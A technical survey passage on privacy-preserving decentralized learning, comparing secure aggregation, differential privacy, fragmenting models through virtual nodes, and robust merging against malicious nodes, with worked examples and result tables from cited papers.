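The threat model assumes that curious nodes can collude but cannot influence which neighbours a node has. To learn the sum over one branch, colluders must occupy $S$ consecutive places on the path to the root. If each node colludes with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^S$. The experiments use $S=4$, so if one node in ten colludes, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

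If a phone goes offline, the group loses that phone's branch but can still train on the rest, because a mini-batch doesn't need any particular set of records. Danner and colleagues simulated 100,000 phones using recorded smartphone behaviour, with transfers limited to 1 Mbps and 2,048-bit encryption keys. In these experiments, groups aborted only if they lost more than about half of their planned members.

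| Features in the data | Largest group | Encrypted message | Time per mini-batch | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 2 kB | 4.5 s | 99.7% |
| 100 | 67 | 2 kB | 5.5 s | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 102 kB | 155 s | 90.4% |
| 10,000 | 67 | 141 kB | 256 s | 85.0% |

The models were linear, with one parameter per feature. For comparison, sending an unencrypted model to the next node takes 0.1 seconds with 100 features and 0.42 seconds with 10,000. A group of 67 nodes processes 67 records at once, so the larger model needs 3.8 seconds per record, about nine times as long as sending it unencrypted. The smaller model needs slightly less time per record than an unencrypted send, although one step on 67 records may not improve the model as much as 67 separate steps.

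Encryption caused most of the delay. The measurements come from unoptimised code on a slow Android device, so current phones should be faster. But the delay grows with model size, and at the measured speed a million-parameter model would need about seven hours per mini-batch. Rounding the gradients made almost no difference to accuracy on a spam dataset and a news dataset, and the simulated models converged within a day.

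*P4L* (Arapakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler chain for phones that are near each other and may have no internet connection. The first phone encrypts its model with its own key. Each later phone adds its model to the encrypted total and passes the result on. The last phone returns the total to the first, which decrypts it and shares the average. If three phones hold 5, 2 and 8, the encrypted totals are 5, 7 and 15. The first phone decrypts only the 15, and the others cannot decrypt anything.

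This works only if the phones don't collude. If the third phone gives the first a copy of what it received, the first can decrypt the 7 and subtract its own 5. In tests on three recent phones, an exchange among the smallest possible group took less than four seconds. Encryption had little effect on accuracy for images and advertising data but reduced it by 3–4% for film reviews.

### Three dropout-resilient protocols

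In *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*, Ghavamipour, Zhao and Turkmen (2024) adapted three federated methods to groups in which every node can contact every other. They assumed that all nodes follow the protocol and that most are honest, while the rest may collude.

In the first protocol, each node splits every parameter of its model into Shamir shares and gives one share to each other node. Each node adds up the shares it holds, and the nodes exchange these totals to recover the summed model. With 50 nodes and a threshold of 26, the protocol still works if 24 nodes drop out.

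The second uses pairwise masks and secret-shares only the private keys used to generate them. If a node drops out after sending its model, the others reconstruct its key and remove the leftover masks.

The third gives node $i$ a mask of the form

$$b_i=A s_i+e_i ,$$

where $A$ is a public matrix, $s_i$ a secret list of numbers and $e_i$ a list of small random errors. Recovering $s_i$ from $b_i$ is a problem known as learning with errors, which cryptographers consider hard even for quantum computers. The nodes secret-share only $s_i$, which needs about 710 entries however large the model is. They then reconstruct the sum of these lists, multiply it by $A$ and subtract the result from the summed masked models. The small errors remain in the sum as noise, which also provides differential privacy.

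| Protocol | Accuracy on photographs, 50 nodes | Computing time, a million parameters, 30% dropouts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.5% | – |
| Sharing every parameter | 74.0% | 984 s |
| Pairwise masks | 73.9% | 11.3 s |
| Learning-with-errors masks | 62.1% | 0.7 s |

The 12-point loss in the last row comes from the noise, since a method that added comparable noise without masks reached 62.7%. Pairwise masks took only 0.77 seconds when no participant dropped out, so almost all their computing time went into recovering from dropouts. These times are from a powerful server, and phones would be slower.

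The number of messages limits all three protocols. If 1,000 nodes all exchange masked models with each other, they send 999,000 messages per round. The protocols are therefore better suited to small groups within a network than to the whole network.

### CESAR, for nodes that send part of a model

Sending only some parameters saves bandwidth but conflicts with masking, because a mask cancels only if both partners send the same parameter. Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues solved this for D-PSGD with a protocol called CESAR (*Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*, 2024).

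Suppose a node has three neighbours. The first selects parameters 1, 2 and 4 to send, the second selects 1 and 2, and the third selects 1 and 3. The neighbours share their selections with one another and exchange seeds. All three then mask parameter 1, and the first two mask parameter 2. No neighbour sends parameters 3 and 4, because each has only one contributor. The node gets a sum of three values for parameter 1 and a sum of two for parameter 2.

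If each node selects a random fraction $\alpha$ of its parameters and the receiver has $d$ neighbours, a neighbour sends an average fraction of

$$\alpha\left(1-(1-\alpha)^{d-1}\right).$$

A node has to select 34.2% of its parameters to send 30% when the receiver has six neighbours. If the receiver has only one neighbour, the formula correctly gives zero, because the merge would be pairwise.

CESAR assumes synchronous rounds, encrypted connections, and nodes that have verified identities and follow the protocol. Each node must coordinate with its neighbours' other neighbours, which averaged 27 nodes in a network of 96 nodes with six neighbours each.

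The table compares CESAR with D-PSGD without masks. The 48 nodes each had six neighbours, learned to classify photographs and sent about 30% of their parameters.

| Parameters sent | Method | Best accuracy | Data per node | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, evenly distributed data | CESAR | 72.4% | 11.6 GB | 3 h 44 min |
| | No masks | 72.4% | 8.6 GB | 2 h 35 min |
| Random, uneven data | CESAR | 50.2% | 8.7 GB | 3 h 6 min |
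| | No masks | 50.4% | 7.9 GB | 2 h 44 min |

CESAR's privacy protection barely reduced accuracy, including for a language model with 124 million parameters. It added 35% more traffic when nodes sent their largest parameters but only 11% when they chose parameters at random. Nodes can describe a random choice with a short seed, whereas they must list the positions of the largest parameters. Even with this overhead, CESAR sent about two thirds less data than D-PSGD, in which nodes shared whole models.

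If a neighbour crashes after agreeing on masks, the receiver discards only the parameters that this neighbour had selected. When 10% of nodes crashed in each round, the best accuracy fell from 72.4% to 72.1% and training took 16% longer. With 20% crashing, the best accuracy fell to 71.5% and training took 21% longer. Neighbours in the simulation received direct notice of each crash, so these figures don't include the time that real nodes would spend waiting for a missing message.

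Colluding nodes can still expose an honest node's value for a parameter if they are the only other contributors to it. CESAR therefore lets nodes require at least $s$ masks on each parameter, which means at least $s+1$ contributors. In simulated random networks of 100 nodes with 25 neighbours each, 15 of them colluding, requiring nine masks left an honest node at risk in 1.45% of networks. Requiring 13 or more left none at risk in 250,000 simulations.

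A stricter requirement makes nodes discard more of the parameters they select. With six neighbours, nodes had to select 53% of their parameters at $s=3$ to keep sending 30%, compared with 34% at $s=1$. Accuracy hardly changed. Traffic rose by 9% when nodes sent their largest parameters and by almost nothing when they chose parameters at random.

### What sums still reveal

A sum contains some information about each model in it. Biswas and colleagues tested membership inference on averages of a victim's model and other nodes' models. They scored the attack by the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random new one. Averaging in one other model sharply reduced this score. When the average included the models of all five of the attacker's neighbours, the score was 0.24 lower than for the victim's model alone. The drop was 0.11 when nodes sent random parts of their models.

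Colluding nodes can also recover a neighbour's value by comparing sums, even when the masks work correctly in every merge. Suppose one node has neighbours A, B and C, which hold 5, 2 and 8, and another has only A and B. The first obtains a sum of 15 and the second obtains 7, so together they can calculate C's value as $15-7=8$.

CESAR's masking requirement doesn't always prevent this. With $s=2$, the second node would receive nothing, because A's and B's parameters would carry only one mask each. But if both colluders also have a neighbour D that holds 4, every parameter has enough masks, and the colluders' sums of 19 and 11 again differ by 8. Two colluders can therefore expose a model on such a graph, even though requiring two masks is meant to stop them. In random networks with 25 neighbours per node, two nodes rarely have such similar neighbours, so the simulated risk would hardly change.

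Every sum that secure aggregation reveals is a linear equation in the nodes' private values, so El Mrini and colleagues' linear-equation attack still works. It is only slower, because an attacker with three neighbours gets one equation per round instead of three.

### Choosing a graph that protects the sums

In the subtraction example, the two colluders share the neighbours A and B, so the four nodes form a loop of four links. In a graph without such loops, two nodes can share at most one neighbour. Subtracting one colluder's sum from the other's then leaves at least two unknown values, as long as each sum includes at least two honest neighbours.

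Larger groups of colluders can combine more sums, but they can isolate one value within a round only if colluders and honest nodes alternate around a loop. The number of colluders must therefore be at least half the number of links in the shortest loop. Dekker and colleagues proposed a defence that uses this limit by avoiding short loops when choosing links. A tree has no loops, so colluders cannot isolate any value in it as long as each sum includes two honest neighbours.

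Learning on a tree is very slow, however. The torus is also a poor choice because it consists entirely of four-link loops. A large random graph is a better compromise. With six neighbours per node, it has on average only about 78 four-link loops, whatever its size, so removing a link from each would hardly slow learning. But nodes have to know about links beyond their own neighbours to find these loops, and attackers who choose their own links can create new ones.

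*Information-Theoretic Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus* (Gupta, Katz and Chopra, 2018) uses masks that cancel only when summed over the whole network. Every node sends a random number to each neighbour over a private link, adds the numbers it receives to its value and subtracts those it sent. The nodes then average the masked values by any ordinary method, even over public links. This makes pairwise merges safe because each exchange reveals only masked values.

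Colluding nodes learn only the sum of the honest nodes' values, unless removing the colluders would split the honest nodes into separate groups. In that case, the colluders learn each group's sum, and Li and colleagues proved that no exact averaging protocol can prevent this. The best graphs for this method therefore have many separate routes between nodes. A ring protects against one colluder, but two can isolate the node between them. A torus protects against any three, but four can surround a node.

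However, nodes cannot train on the intermediate results, which consist mostly of masks. On the 10-by-10 torus, reducing disagreement a hundredfold takes 58 rounds without masks, but reaching the same precision takes about 232 rounds if the masks are a million times as large as the differences between the models. This may be acceptable for computing one average, but nodes in gossip learning normally train after every merge.

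### Waiting for the group

In ordinary gossip learning, a node merges each model as soon as it arrives. With secure aggregation, the members of a group must find one another, exchange keys and wait for the slowest member before anyone can use the result. CESAR lengthened training by 11% to 57% across the tested settings, even though all the simulated nodes ran on three computers in a laboratory. In the chain of nearby phones, the first phone allows a fixed time for each of the others, so at five seconds each, a group of ten may wait 45 seconds before timing out.

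Churn disrupts large groups more often than small ones. If each phone has a 1% chance of dropping out during the exchange, a group of seven stays complete 93% of the time, but a group of 67 only 51% of the time. The Szeged protocol avoids most of this problem by accepting incomplete sums, while pairwise masking requires extra work to remove the uncancelled masks left by missing nodes.

Choosing peers at random adds another delay. In a push protocol, a node doesn't know who else is about to send a model to the same receiver, so it can't agree on masks with them. If nodes pull models, the receiver can introduce its chosen peers to one another, but this takes an extra message exchange each round. A malicious receiver could also invite one victim and six accomplices, then subtract the accomplices' models from the sum to recover the victim's. Masks also make malicious senders harder to stop, because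 most robust merge rules require access to each model separately.

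## Hiding a node's contribution with noise or model fragments

Masks hide individual models but leave the sum exact, and colluding nodes can learn about those models by comparing exact sums. Nodes can instead add noise that stays in the result, so no one can calculate any contribution exactly. Differential privacy measures how much protection this gives.

### What differential privacy guarantees

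Let $M(D)$ be everything an observer sees when the nodes hold the data $D$, and let $D'$ be the same data with one contribution changed. A protocol is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible observations,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Changing one contribution can therefore make an observation at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$ for rare exceptions, often 1 in 100,000. Suppose an attacker initially thinks a record is equally likely to be in the data or not. Ignoring $\delta$, the attacker can become at most 73% sure if $\varepsilon=1$, 98% sure if $\varepsilon=4$ and 99.97% sure if $\varepsilon=8$. These limits hold for every possible attack, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that researchers try.

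The guarantee depends on what counts as one contribution. Under record-level privacy, $D$ and $D'$ differ in a single record, while under node-level privacy they differ in everything one node holds. Suppose a node has 250 records, clips each record's gradient to length 1 and sends the average. Replacing one record changes the average by at most 2/250, but replacing all of them can change it by 2, so hiding the whole node takes 250 times as much noise. In the original gossip learning setting, each node holds one record, so the two guarantees are the same.

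Every release also reduces privacy. With the same noise each time, $T$ releases reveal as much as one release of a contribution $\sqrt T$ times as large, so protecting 100 training steps takes ten times as much noise per step as protecting one.

### The price of having no trusted server

Suppose 100 nodes each hold a number between 0 and 1 and want to know the average. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise that hides one such number. According to a standard formula in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*,

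$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 4.8 for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$.

A trusted server can compute the exact average before adding noise. One node can change this average by at most 1/100, so noise of $\sigma/100$ is enough. Without a trusted server, each node has to add noise of $\sigma$ to its own number before sending it. Averaging 100 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{100}$, which leaves an error of $\sigma/10$.

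| 100 nodes | Noise each node adds | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server adds the noise | None | $\sigma/100\approx0.05$ |
| Each node protects itself | $\sigma$ | $\sigma/10\approx0.48$ |
| Nodes add noise before secure aggregation | $\sigma/10$ | $\sigma/100\approx0.05$ |

For numbers between 0 and 1, an error of 0.48 makes the average useless. A network using local noise would need 10,000 nodes to match the accuracy a trusted server achieves with 100. Secure aggregation removes this difference because an observer sees only the sum, which contains every node's noise.

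Ordinary gossip offers no such protection because nodes send their values directly to one another. *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018) notes that earlier private averaging protocols typically had each node add its own gradually decaying noise, and that they lost accuracy, gave weak privacy guarantees, or both.

### How mixing hides distant nodes

Gossip can recover part of the loss because a distant observer sees a node's value only after merges have combined it with other nodes' noise. Suppose 100 nodes each add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ once, then merge until every node's value has a weight of 1/100. The combined noise has standard deviation $\sigma/10$, while each node's value has shrunk by a factor of 100. The value is therefore ten times smaller relative to the noise, which makes it harder to detect.

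Privacy loss grows with the square of this ratio of value to noise. If we set the loss at 1 when an observer sees a value hidden only by its own noise, the loss is 1/100 after complete mixing.

*Muffliato* (2022), by Cyffers, Even and colleagues, introduced this analysis for gossip. In the Muffliato algorithm, nodes add noise once and then merge repeatedly. Averaged over all $n$ nodes, the privacy loss towards an observer $v$ is at most

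$$\frac{T_v}{n},$$

where $T_v$ is the number of messages $v$ receives. Each message is a linear equation in the nodes' noisy values, so it can reveal at most as much as one noisy value, although that loss may be spread over many nodes. In a network of 1,000 nodes with six neighbours each, 20 merges give an observer 120 messages, and the average loss is at most 12% of the loss under purely local noise.

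Small or slowly mixing networks gain little. On the 100-node torus, each node receives 232 messages in the 58 rounds needed to reduce disagreement a hundredfold, which is more than enough to solve for 100 noisy values. On the line A–B–C, node A needs only two messages from B to calculate C's noisy value, so C has no protection beyond its own noise.

The average also hides large differences between nodes. The first message from an attacker's neighbour contains no other node's noise, so mixing doesn't protect that neighbour at all. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms* criticises Muffliato's measure for averaging over all possible positions of the attacker instead of guaranteeing protection against the worst position.

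### When gossip matches a trusted server

In training, nodes add a new gradient and new noise in every round. In *Differential Privacy Analysis of Decentralized Gossip Averaging under Varying Threat Models*, Koskela and Kulkarni (2025) calculated how the privacy loss accumulates. In the current revision, an observer sees one node's noisy model in each of $T$ rounds on a fixed graph. The aim is to hide another node's entire contribution from this observer.

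If each node relied only on its own noise, the total loss would be $T$. A trusted server that released only noisy sums would reduce it to $T/n$. Koskela and Kulkarni proved that gossip achieves

$$\frac{T}{n}-c\;\le\;\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{T}{n}+c$$

under a condition on the gossip matrix, where $c$ depends on the graph and the two nodes but not on $T$. Leaving $c$ aside, 100 rounds among 100 nodes then reveal no more than a single value hidden by local noise. The bound that came with Muffliato grew with $T^2$, which made it unsuitable for long training runs.

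The condition concerns contributions that change from round to round. Let $g_{ik}(\theta)$ measure how strongly node $i$'s model responds when node $k$'s contribution oscillates at frequency $\theta$. For observed node $i$ and target $j$, the condition is

$$\frac{|g_{ij}(\theta)|^2}{\sum_k |g_{ik}(\theta)|^2}\le\frac1n\qquad\text{for every }\theta .$$

The numerator is the target's signal and the denominator is the noise from all nodes. For a constant contribution, the ratio is exactly $1/n$ because repeated merging spreads the contribution evenly. A varying contribution may affect nearby nodes more strongly before merging spreads it.

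On a ring of 100 nodes with equal merge weights, the condition fails for any two nodes within 16 hops of each other, so it fails for 32 of the 99 possible observers of each node. When it fails, the loss still grows at most in proportion to $T$, but the upper bound on its growth rate is higher than with a trusted server.

A curious node in ordinary gossip sees more than this observer because it receives each neighbour's message separately. Secure summation, which is secure aggregation over a node's neighbours, removes this advantage. On a torus, for example, a node would see only the sum of its four neighbours' messages. In the first round, the noise of four nodes, instead of one, would hide each neighbour's contribution, so the loss would fall from 1 to 1/4.

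An early version of Koskela and Kulkarni's paper tested secure summation on a random graph of 100 nodes in which each pair had a 20% chance of being linked. For contributions fixed in advance, the loss approached $T/n$. For training, their bound with secure summation eventually became worse than their bound without it, which they took as a sign that the secure summation bound could be improved. That version also accounted for a curious node subtracting its own noise, which they expected to matter little. The condition in the current version treats the observed node's noise as unknown.

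The current version also shows that, for losses with a single, well-defined minimum, the main error from noise shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$ if the condition holds for all pairs of nodes. This matches the rate with a trusted server.

However, the privacy proof doesn't fully extend from averaging to training. The privacy theorem for contributions that depend on earlier results requires a node to compute them only from its own data, independent randomness and what the observer has already seen. In gradient training, a node computes its gradient on a model the observer hasn't seen, and this model contains noise that reaches the observer later. Koskela and Kulkarni acknowledge that gradient training therefore doesn't meet the theorem's requirements. The theorem also doesn't cover gossip learning, which uses random pushes instead of a fixed, symmetric gossip matrix.

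### Noise that cancels between nodes

Nodes can protect themselves with a lot of noise and still get an accurate average if most of the noise cancels. In DECOR, a protocol that Koskela and Kulkarni use for comparison, each pair of neighbours uses a shared secret to generate noise that cancels, like the masks in secure aggregation. Unlike those masks, the noise is limited in size and stays in the models while nodes train and merge. Each node also adds a little independent noise, because an exact average would itself reveal information.

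DECOR protects against an observer who sees every message in the network, provided the shared secrets stay secret, but its noise disturbs training until merging cancels it. In tests with 50 nodes learning to recognize handwritten digits, Koskela and Kulkarni observed this most clearly on sparse graphs with strict privacy limits. They argue that plain gossip can offer a better trade-off if the observer sees only one node's model.

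Cancellation fails when a partner drops out. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms* addresses this with INCA, in which each node cancels its own noise instead of relying on a partner. The node splits its private value $x_i$, plus a small permanent noise $\eta_i$, into random parts that it adds over $T$ rounds:

$$y_i^{(t)}=\sum_j W_{ij}\,y_j^{(t-1)}+z_{i,t},\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}z_{i,t}=x_i+\eta_i .$$

Suppose a node holds 0.5 and its permanent noise is 0.1. It might start with 1.6 and then add −3, 4 and −2 over the next three rounds, for a total of 0.6. Its neighbours mix each part with other values before the next part arrives. Since merging preserves the network's average, only the permanent noise affects the result. If every node completes the protocol, the result is about as accurate as with a trusted server.

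If the node leaves after adding the −3, it has contributed −1.4 instead of 0.6, and the average over 100 nodes is wrong by 0.02. INCA reduces this error by releasing the private value gradually along with the noise, so the noise can be smaller. In the paper's experiments, INCA lost significantly less accuracy from dropouts than existing methods.

INCA's privacy guarantee holds against an attacker who knows which nodes contacted each other, controls some of them and intercepts some messages. It requires honest nodes to have enough varied exchanges with each other whose contents the attacker cannot read. The researchers also proved that privacy can fail if neighbours never change and the attacker continually observes at least two honest nodes.

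Changing neighbours therefore helps, but ordinary gossip learning still doesn't fit INCA, which needs synchronous rounds and a merge that preserves the average. A push that changes only the receiver would leave some noise uncancelled. INCA also computes only one average, so for each training step, nodes would need several rounds to hide their gradients and several more to average the result.

### Reducing noise and correcting bias

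*Private Decentralized Optimization with Noise Reduction and Bias Correction* (Fan, Luo and Zhang, September 2026) assumes that an observer sees every message. Mixing then offers no protection, so each node has to add enough noise to hide its own records. The paper's method, PRDO, is designed to reduce the damage from that noise.

In every round after the first, a node updates its training direction $v$ by

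$$v^{t}=(1-\gamma)v^{t-1}+\gamma g^{t}+(1-\gamma)d^{t}+\gamma\xi^{t},$$

where $g^t$ is the new gradient, $d^t$ is the change in the gradient on the same examples since the previous model, and $\xi^t$ is noise. The old direction already contains noise, so reusing it costs no extra privacy. The gradient changes little if the model moves only slightly, which means that the node can clip the change to a much shorter length than the gradient itself.

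Suppose the node clips the gradient to 1 and the change in the gradient to 0.1, and $\gamma=0.1$. One record can then affect the new part of the direction by at most $0.1\cdot1+0.9\cdot0.1=0.19$ times as much as it would affect a full gradient, so the node needs only 19% as much new noise for the same privacy. Noise carried over from earlier rounds eventually brings the total to about 44%. But successive directions share much of this noise, so it averages out more slowly over the rounds.

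PRDO also corrects for heterogeneous data, which pulls each node's model toward its own local solution. It uses a known correction called Exact Diffusion. Each node records the change that the last correction and merge made to its locally trained model, then adds the same change before the next merge. Once training settles, this change exactly cancels the local pull.

Fan and colleagues tested PRDO on classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, using ten nodes that held heterogeneous data and were arranged in a ring. The table gives accuracy for $\delta=10^{-5}$.

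| Method | $\varepsilon=4$ | $\varepsilon=6$ | $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise, no correction | 47.8% | 48.7% | 49.0% |
| Bias correction | 53.0% | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Bias correction and noise reduction (PRDO) | 53.4% | 54.3% | 54.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from bias correction, while noise reduction added at most 0.4 percentage points. Neither uses extra bandwidth, since each node still sends one model per neighbour per round. But even at the strictest setting, the privacy guarantee would allow an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data to become 98% sure. The guarantee also covers only single records, not a node's whole dataset.

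The convergence proof assumes that gradients are never large enough to be clipped, and Fan and colleagues leave the effect of clipping to future work. In their bound, the error from privacy noise also grows with the number of rounds in a long run, so training for longer can make the guaranteed result worse.

### Learning one record at a time

In *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (Bayram, Belabbas and Başar, September 2026), each node holds a single record. One node, the learner, updates a shared model until it has memorised one other node's record, then moves on to the next, so the nodes don't train separate models in parallel.

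1. The node whose record is next, called the teacher, computes an update to the model, clips it and adds noise. It chooses an update that should still work well under the worst disturbance of a given size.
2. The nodes whose records the model already knows each remove the part of the update that would change the output for their own record. They average the results by gossip and repeat this until the update no longer affects any of their records.
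3. The learner applies the update. The nodes repeat the process until the model has learned the teacher's record.

In a simple test, the model learned to classify points as inside or outside a circle from the records of 20 nodes in turn, without forgetting earlier ones. The process requires a lot of communication because each update involves several projections, each of which takes many rounds of gossip. Gossip also took longer as more nodes joined the group whose records the model had to preserve.

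Only the teacher receives differential privacy, and the guarantee weakens with every update. Bayram and colleagues add up the privacy losses, so $K$ updates with parameter $\varepsilon$ give a total of $K\varepsilon$. They used $\varepsilon = 3$ in the circle test, so ten updates would give a total of 30, which guarantees practically nothing. More careful accounting could give a lower total.

Nodes whose records the model has already learned mask their projections with random weights in the early gossip rounds. If a node has at least two neighbours and no nodes collude, another node cannot determine its projection exactly or narrow it to a finite range.

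The learner's guarantee is much weaker, because it requires only that the shared models give the same output for the learner's record and at least one other. If no suitable record exists yet, the learner invents one close to its own. An attacker that narrowed the possibilities to these two records would still know the learner's data approximately.

### Sending fragments through virtual nodes

Shatter, described in *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2024), divides each model among several virtual nodes instead of adding noise. Virtual nodes are small programs that send and receive messages on a real node's behalf. Shatter sends every part of the model, but to different recipients, whereas earlier methods sent only part of it to save bandwidth.

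In each round, a node trains its model, splits the parameters into $k$ random, non-overlapping fragments, and gives one to each of its $k$ virtual nodes. All nodes use the same split throughout training. Each virtual node exchanges its fragment with $r$ others on a random graph that changes every round, then forwards what it receives to its real node. The real node averages the received values with its own, parameter by parameter. Recipients don't know which real node a fragment came from.

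In a network of 100 nodes with eight virtual nodes each and $r=8$, a real node receives 64 fragments per round. These fragments contain as many parameters as eight whole models but come from about half of the other nodes instead of eight, which makes it harder to assemble any one node's model.

Sending only part of a model does not always protect a node's images. In tests, gradient inversion still recovered recognisable photographs when nodes sent the eighth of the parameters that had changed most. When nodes sent a random eighth, it produced blurry images that revealed almost nothing. However, sending only one random eighth made accuracy on CIFAR-10 16.9 percentage points lower than sending whole models. Shatter avoids this loss by sending the other fragments too.

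The next table compares Shatter with Epidemic Learning, the same protocol without virtual nodes, on 100 nodes with very uneven CIFAR-10 data. The membership inference score is the chance that the attack ranks a training record above a new one. The linkability attack tries to identify which node's data produced a fragment. In both attacks, the attacker filled in missing parameters with the average model from the previous round.

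| | Epidemic Learning | Shatter, 16 virtual nodes | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy during training | 51.7% | 55.3% | 10% |
| Membership inference, median score | 88% | 58% | 50% |
| Linkability, median success | 36.5% | 2.5% | 1% |

Even two virtual nodes per real node reduced the membership inference score to 83%. In gradient inversion tests with 16 virtual nodes, the researchers could no longer recognise anything in the reconstructed images. Shatter also reduced membership inference on short social media posts and film ratings, without making the models less accurate. The improvement on the posts was only about four points because the attack was already weak without Shatter.

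For comparison, the researchers ran Muffliato on the same photographs, with ten merges per training round. Noise of 0.025 per parameter barely reduced membership inference. With 0.05, training broke down after about 45 rounds, and with 0.1 the models failed to learn. The very uneven data made this a difficult test for noise.

Shatter needed no more training rounds than Epidemic Learning, but each round requires more communication. With $k$ virtual nodes per real node, Shatter generates $2+1/r$ times the traffic of sending whole models directly and $2k+k/r$ times as many messages. For $k=8$ and $r=8$, this means 2.1 times the traffic and 17 times as many messages. Sending messages through virtual nodes also adds delay, especially if those nodes run far from their real node. The researchers expect this delay to matter little because computing gradients takes up most of the training time.

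### What fragments don't guarantee

Biswas and colleagues proved a limit on how much the parameters an attacker receives in Shatter can reveal about the parameters it doesn't receive, assuming that the parameters follow a normal distribution. This limit doesn't cover how much the received parameters reveal about the training data, and Shatter doesn't provide differential privacy.

The protection also depends on nodes not colluding, because curious nodes that pool their fragments obtain larger parts of each model. If all the other nodes collude, the victim has no more protection than in Epidemic Learning. Shatter also assumes that every participant has a verified identity and follows the protocol, and that nobody can discover which virtual nodes belong to the same node. On an open network, an attacker could create many identities to collect more fragments.

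Linear models are especially exposed when each node holds one record, because an attacker that knows the previous parameters can work out the record's features from a single training step. If the model is split among eight virtual nodes, one fragment could still reveal an eighth of a person's record. If that fragment lacks the constant term, it would reveal only the ratios between those features.

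## Achieving robustness and privacy together, and the cost in speed

Most robust merge rules have to compare individual models, which secure aggregation hides. A node that receives only the sum of seven masked models cannot clip or discard the one that came from an attacker. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) cites a federated learning experiment in which two malicious phones among 20,000 planted a backdoor in a keyboard's word predictor. The system used both secure aggregation and noise, but the backdoor worked 94% of the time.

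Defences against malicious nodes can also weaken privacy. Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* that these defences usually need access to other nodes' models, which makes it easier to infer those nodes' data. Adding noise to models instead of masking them leaves every model visible to these defences, but it makes honest models look like outliers.

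### How much room noise gives an attacker

Suppose two honest nodes hold identical models with a million parameters, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. The distance between the noisy models is then about

$$\sqrt{10^6\cdot 2\cdot 0.01^2}=\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1 .$$

If the models had differed by 1 before the noise, they would be $\sqrt{201}\approx14.2$ apart after it, so a filter can hardly distinguish the two cases. A filter that accepts honest models at this distance must also accept an attacker's model there.

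Noise moves each honest model by about 10 in a random direction, but an attacker doesn't have to add it. The attacker can instead move the noiseless model by 10 in a harmful direction, which puts it $\sqrt{10^2+10^2}\approx14.1$ from the receiver's noisy model, as far away as an honest one. Several attackers can push in the same direction, as in the "a little is enough" attack. If 20 of 100 nodes do this, they shift a plain average by 2, while the honest nodes' noise shifts it by only about 0.9.

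Comparing directions doesn't solve the problem. Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. If two honest nodes make the same update of length 1 and each adds noise of length 10, the similarity of their updates falls from 1 to about 0.01.

### The joint cost of noise and robust merging

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They consider $n$ nodes with $m$ records each, of which $f$ nodes are malicious. A curious server coordinates training, so each honest node has to protect its own records with differential privacy. For a model with $d$ parameters, the error is at least, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

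$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}}_{\text{privacy}}+\underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2}}_{\text{interaction}}+\underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\,G^2}_{\text{robustness}} ,$$

where $G^2$ measures heterogeneity. The first term remains if every node is honest, and the third remains if nobody needs privacy. The middle term appears only when a system needs both. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it, as does halving the number of records per node.

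For large models, the interaction term can be small compared with the privacy term. With a million parameters and 20 malicious nodes, the privacy term is 50,000 times as large. But this requires a merge rule designed for noisy models. For the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, the best guarantee multiplies the interaction term by the number of parameters, $d$, which makes it 20 times as large as the privacy term.

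Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) reaches the lower bound. It considers every group of $n-f$ models, finds the group that varies least in its most variable direction, and averages that group. In the example above, noise moves each honest model by 10, but this movement is spread over a million directions, so 80 honest models vary by at most about 1.1 in any direction. If 20 attackers all shift their models by 10 in the same direction, a group of 80 that includes all of them varies by more than 4 in that direction. SMEA can therefore exclude a coordinated attack that a distance filter would miss.

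Checking every group is impractical, however, because 100 nodes, 20 of them malicious, form about $5\times10^{20}$ groups. A later rule called CAF avoids this search, but Allouah and colleagues note that its running time still grows with the cube of the number of parameters. They argue that under worst-case assumptions, no system can be private, robust and efficient at once, and that designers should say which of the three they relaxed.

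Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, found a similar interaction without a server. In their version of D-PSGD, each node adds noise to its model after the training step, sends the noisy model to its neighbours and uses a robust rule to merge the models it receives. They describe each rule by a constant $\rho$, such that the merged model differs from a weighted average of the honest models by at most $\rho$ times the distance from that average to the farthest honest model.

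Noise increases this distance. If the honest models are identical and no noise is added, a rule with $\rho=0.1$ makes no error. If noise moves each model by about 10, the same rule can be wrong by about 1 in every merge. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend rules with a small $\rho$ that also give honest nodes nearly equal influence over the network's average.

### Staying between the honest models

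*ImprovDML* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses merge rules that keep the merged model within the region between the honest models, known as their convex hull. For three honest models with two parameters each, this region is the triangle with the models at its corners. An attacker can influence where in the triangle the merged model ends up, but cannot move it outside. Each node then averages the merged model with its own noisy model.

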